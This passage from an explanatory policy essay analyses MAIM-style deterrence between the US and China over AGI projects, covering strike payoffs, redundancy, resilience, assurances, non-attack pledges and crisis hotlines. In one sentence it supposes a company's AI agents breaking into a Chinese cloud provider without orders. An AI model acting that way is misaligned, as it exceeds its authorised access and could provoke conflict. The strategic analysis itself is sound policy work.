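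An exercise would cost little and might show that the attacks are a bad idea. Officials would have to say which buildings they would hit, how they would know that China was close to AGI, and what China would do next. They may have no good way to know how close China is. Stokes himself allows that AGI might arrive gradually and without outsiders being able to observe it, so a president could start a war over a project that was years from success or had already finished.

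Discussing strikes in public is risky even if no one orders them. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, compares the idea to terrorism, stresses the think tank's ties to the US government, and warns that some of the report's ideas could become government policy. The commentary is propaganda as well as a reaction, so it doesn't prove that Chinese leaders are afraid. But if they came to expect an American attack whatever they did, they would have less reason to show restraint.

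### Why retaliation may not be enough

In the attacker's rule, S is what an attacker expects to lose by holding back, and a state that fears a rival's AI project has a high S. In the invented example, with the believed chance of retaliation (r) at 0.5, the attacker expects to lose 95 by attacking, so it is deterred if it hopes to gain only 80. If it also expects to lose 30 by letting the other side get ahead, its gain from attacking rises to 110 and it attacks. Even if it were certain to be identified, its expected loss would rise only to 105, so it would still attack.

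Redundancy can deter an attack when the threat of retaliation does not. If spare capacity halves the value of the damage, the gain falls to (0.8 × 50) + 30 = 70, well below 95. But this works only while S stays under 55, and MAIM is meant for situations in which S is much larger. With S at 500 and no redundancy, retaliation would have to inflict a loss of about 1,278 to deter the attack, more than six times the 200 in the example, and few threats short of nuclear war could do that.

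The rule adds the whole of S to the attacker's gain, which assumes that any attack would keep the attacker from falling behind. Sabotage that only delays the other project averts only part of that loss. If good backups let the project recover so quickly that an attack would avert only a tenth of an S of 500, the gain would be 40 + 50 = 90, and the threat of retaliation would again be enough to deter it. In a race between great powers, the main benefit of redundancy may therefore be to convince a frightened rival that sabotage won't keep it from falling behind.

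If redundancy makes sabotage ineffective, a rival may look for another form of attack that would work. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. Redundancy also takes years to build, and a rival that expects to lose its chance has a reason to attack before the work is finished. These are the best arguments for MAIM's advice against hardening. They apply mainly to countries that believe they are about to lose everything, and redundancy alone does not change that belief.

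### Resilience and assurances

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to deter conflict by making its AI industry more resilient. They draw on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Submarines, for example, could survive an attack, so leaders had less reason to launch missiles at the first alarm.

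The strategy needs less cooperation than any alternative, because the United States could improve its backups without China's permission and prove through public tests that they work. It would, however, have to build and guard more sites. An AI project that survives an attack may also go on to overtake the attacker's, whereas a missile submarine only guarantees that its owner can retaliate. China would therefore want to know what the protected computers were for. A reserve that keeps hospitals running is reassuring, but the same chips could train a more powerful model, and an outsider would need access to the data centre's records to know how they were being used.

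In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war. An assurance about how a country would use advanced AI would reduce S directly, but it faces Fearon's commitment problem. Delaney doubts that any American promise could bind the United States if it no longer had to fear other countries. One idea he considers is to build American AI systems with a rule against helping to overthrow a foreign government. The systems would also have to stop anyone from building a successor without that rule.

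Checking such a promise would be extremely difficult. Chinese inspectors would have to see the rule, confirm that training had made the model obey it, verify that the model they examined was the one in use, and rule out a secret second model. Nobody can yet examine a model and guarantee how it will behave in every situation, so even complete access might not be enough. Assurances about things inspectors can count, such as the number of chips at a site, would be more believable but more limited.

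### A pledge and a channel

China and the United States could also promise not to attack each other's AI facilities, as India and Pakistan have done for their nuclear sites. Each could list its largest data centres, and the promise would cover those sites in peacetime. Satellite images and electricity records could confirm that the sites existed. A missile strike would be an obvious breach, but investigators might mistake covert sabotage for a breakdown, so the two governments would need a way to examine suspicious failures together. Companies would probably resist showing a foreign government the records needed for a joint inquiry.

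An unconditional pledge would also protect the project that a rival feared most. If Chinese leaders believed that a listed site was running a recursion, they might break the pledge and attack. The pledge would be more durable if a site lost its protection when its owner refused inspection. Hendrycks and Khoja mention location checks on chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. An AI inspector could perhaps examine sensitive records and report only whether the owner had broken the rules, provided both sides trusted the inspector. Military sites would need separate treatment, because neither country is likely to open them to inspection or to spare them in a war.

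The governments have made more progress on talking to each other. CNAS notes that President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. On 25 September, after another summit, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. American officials call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The different names suggest that the two sides may not yet agree on the subject of the talks.

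A direct line between governments can stop one from mistaking an accident for an attack. During the Arab–Israeli war in June 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to explain that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese cloud provider, Washington could use such a line to say that it had not ordered the intrusion. Beijing would want evidence, such as the agents' activity logs, so it would help if the two governments agreed beforehand on what they would share.

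A crisis communication channel helps only if the other side answers. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even when both sides talk, a channel can't reassure a government that correctly understands what its rival is doing and still fears it.

### Protecting one's own projects while threatening others'

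A state can, without contradiction, deter attacks on its own AI projects while threatening those of others. Nuclear powers have for decades threatened each other with the kind of attack they most want to avoid. But the two aims work against each other when rival states both pursue them. If American threats of retaliation convince China that sabotage is too dangerous, and Chinese threats do the same to the United States, the fear of sabotage no longer restrains either side's AI projects.

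Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would reject MAIM, promise massive retaliation for sabotage, harden its data centres and hide its projects' progress. They call this risky but don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. The strategy would leave an American victory in the race possible, but that is also the outcome most likely to frighten China into attacking early.

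A government's public justifications can also cause it trouble. If the United States adopted Harding's proposal and treated an attack on a critical American company as an attack on the country, China could do the same for its own companies, and an American strike on a Chinese data centre would be an act of war by America's own standard. The United States would also look inconsistent if it threatened sanctions for stolen model weights while its agencies were preparing, as Stokes recommends, to steal China's. Other countries would then be less willing to join the sanctions.

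A government could avoid most of this by applying one rule to everybody. It would promise to respond to attacks on ordinary cloud services and on AI projects open to inspection, wherever they are, but would make no such promise for secret attempts at a recursion. The United States would have to accept that its own secret projects were unprotected, which its companies and armed forces would surely oppose.

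Much of the protection that governments want doesn't conflict with MAIM. Air defences and distant backups for a cloud region in the Gulf guard against Iran without making an American training run in Texas any harder for China to sabotage. Better security against ordinary criminals still leaves the most capable state hackers a way in. The conflict becomes serious when a government protects its most advanced training sites so well that a frightened great power could stop the training only with a large attack.
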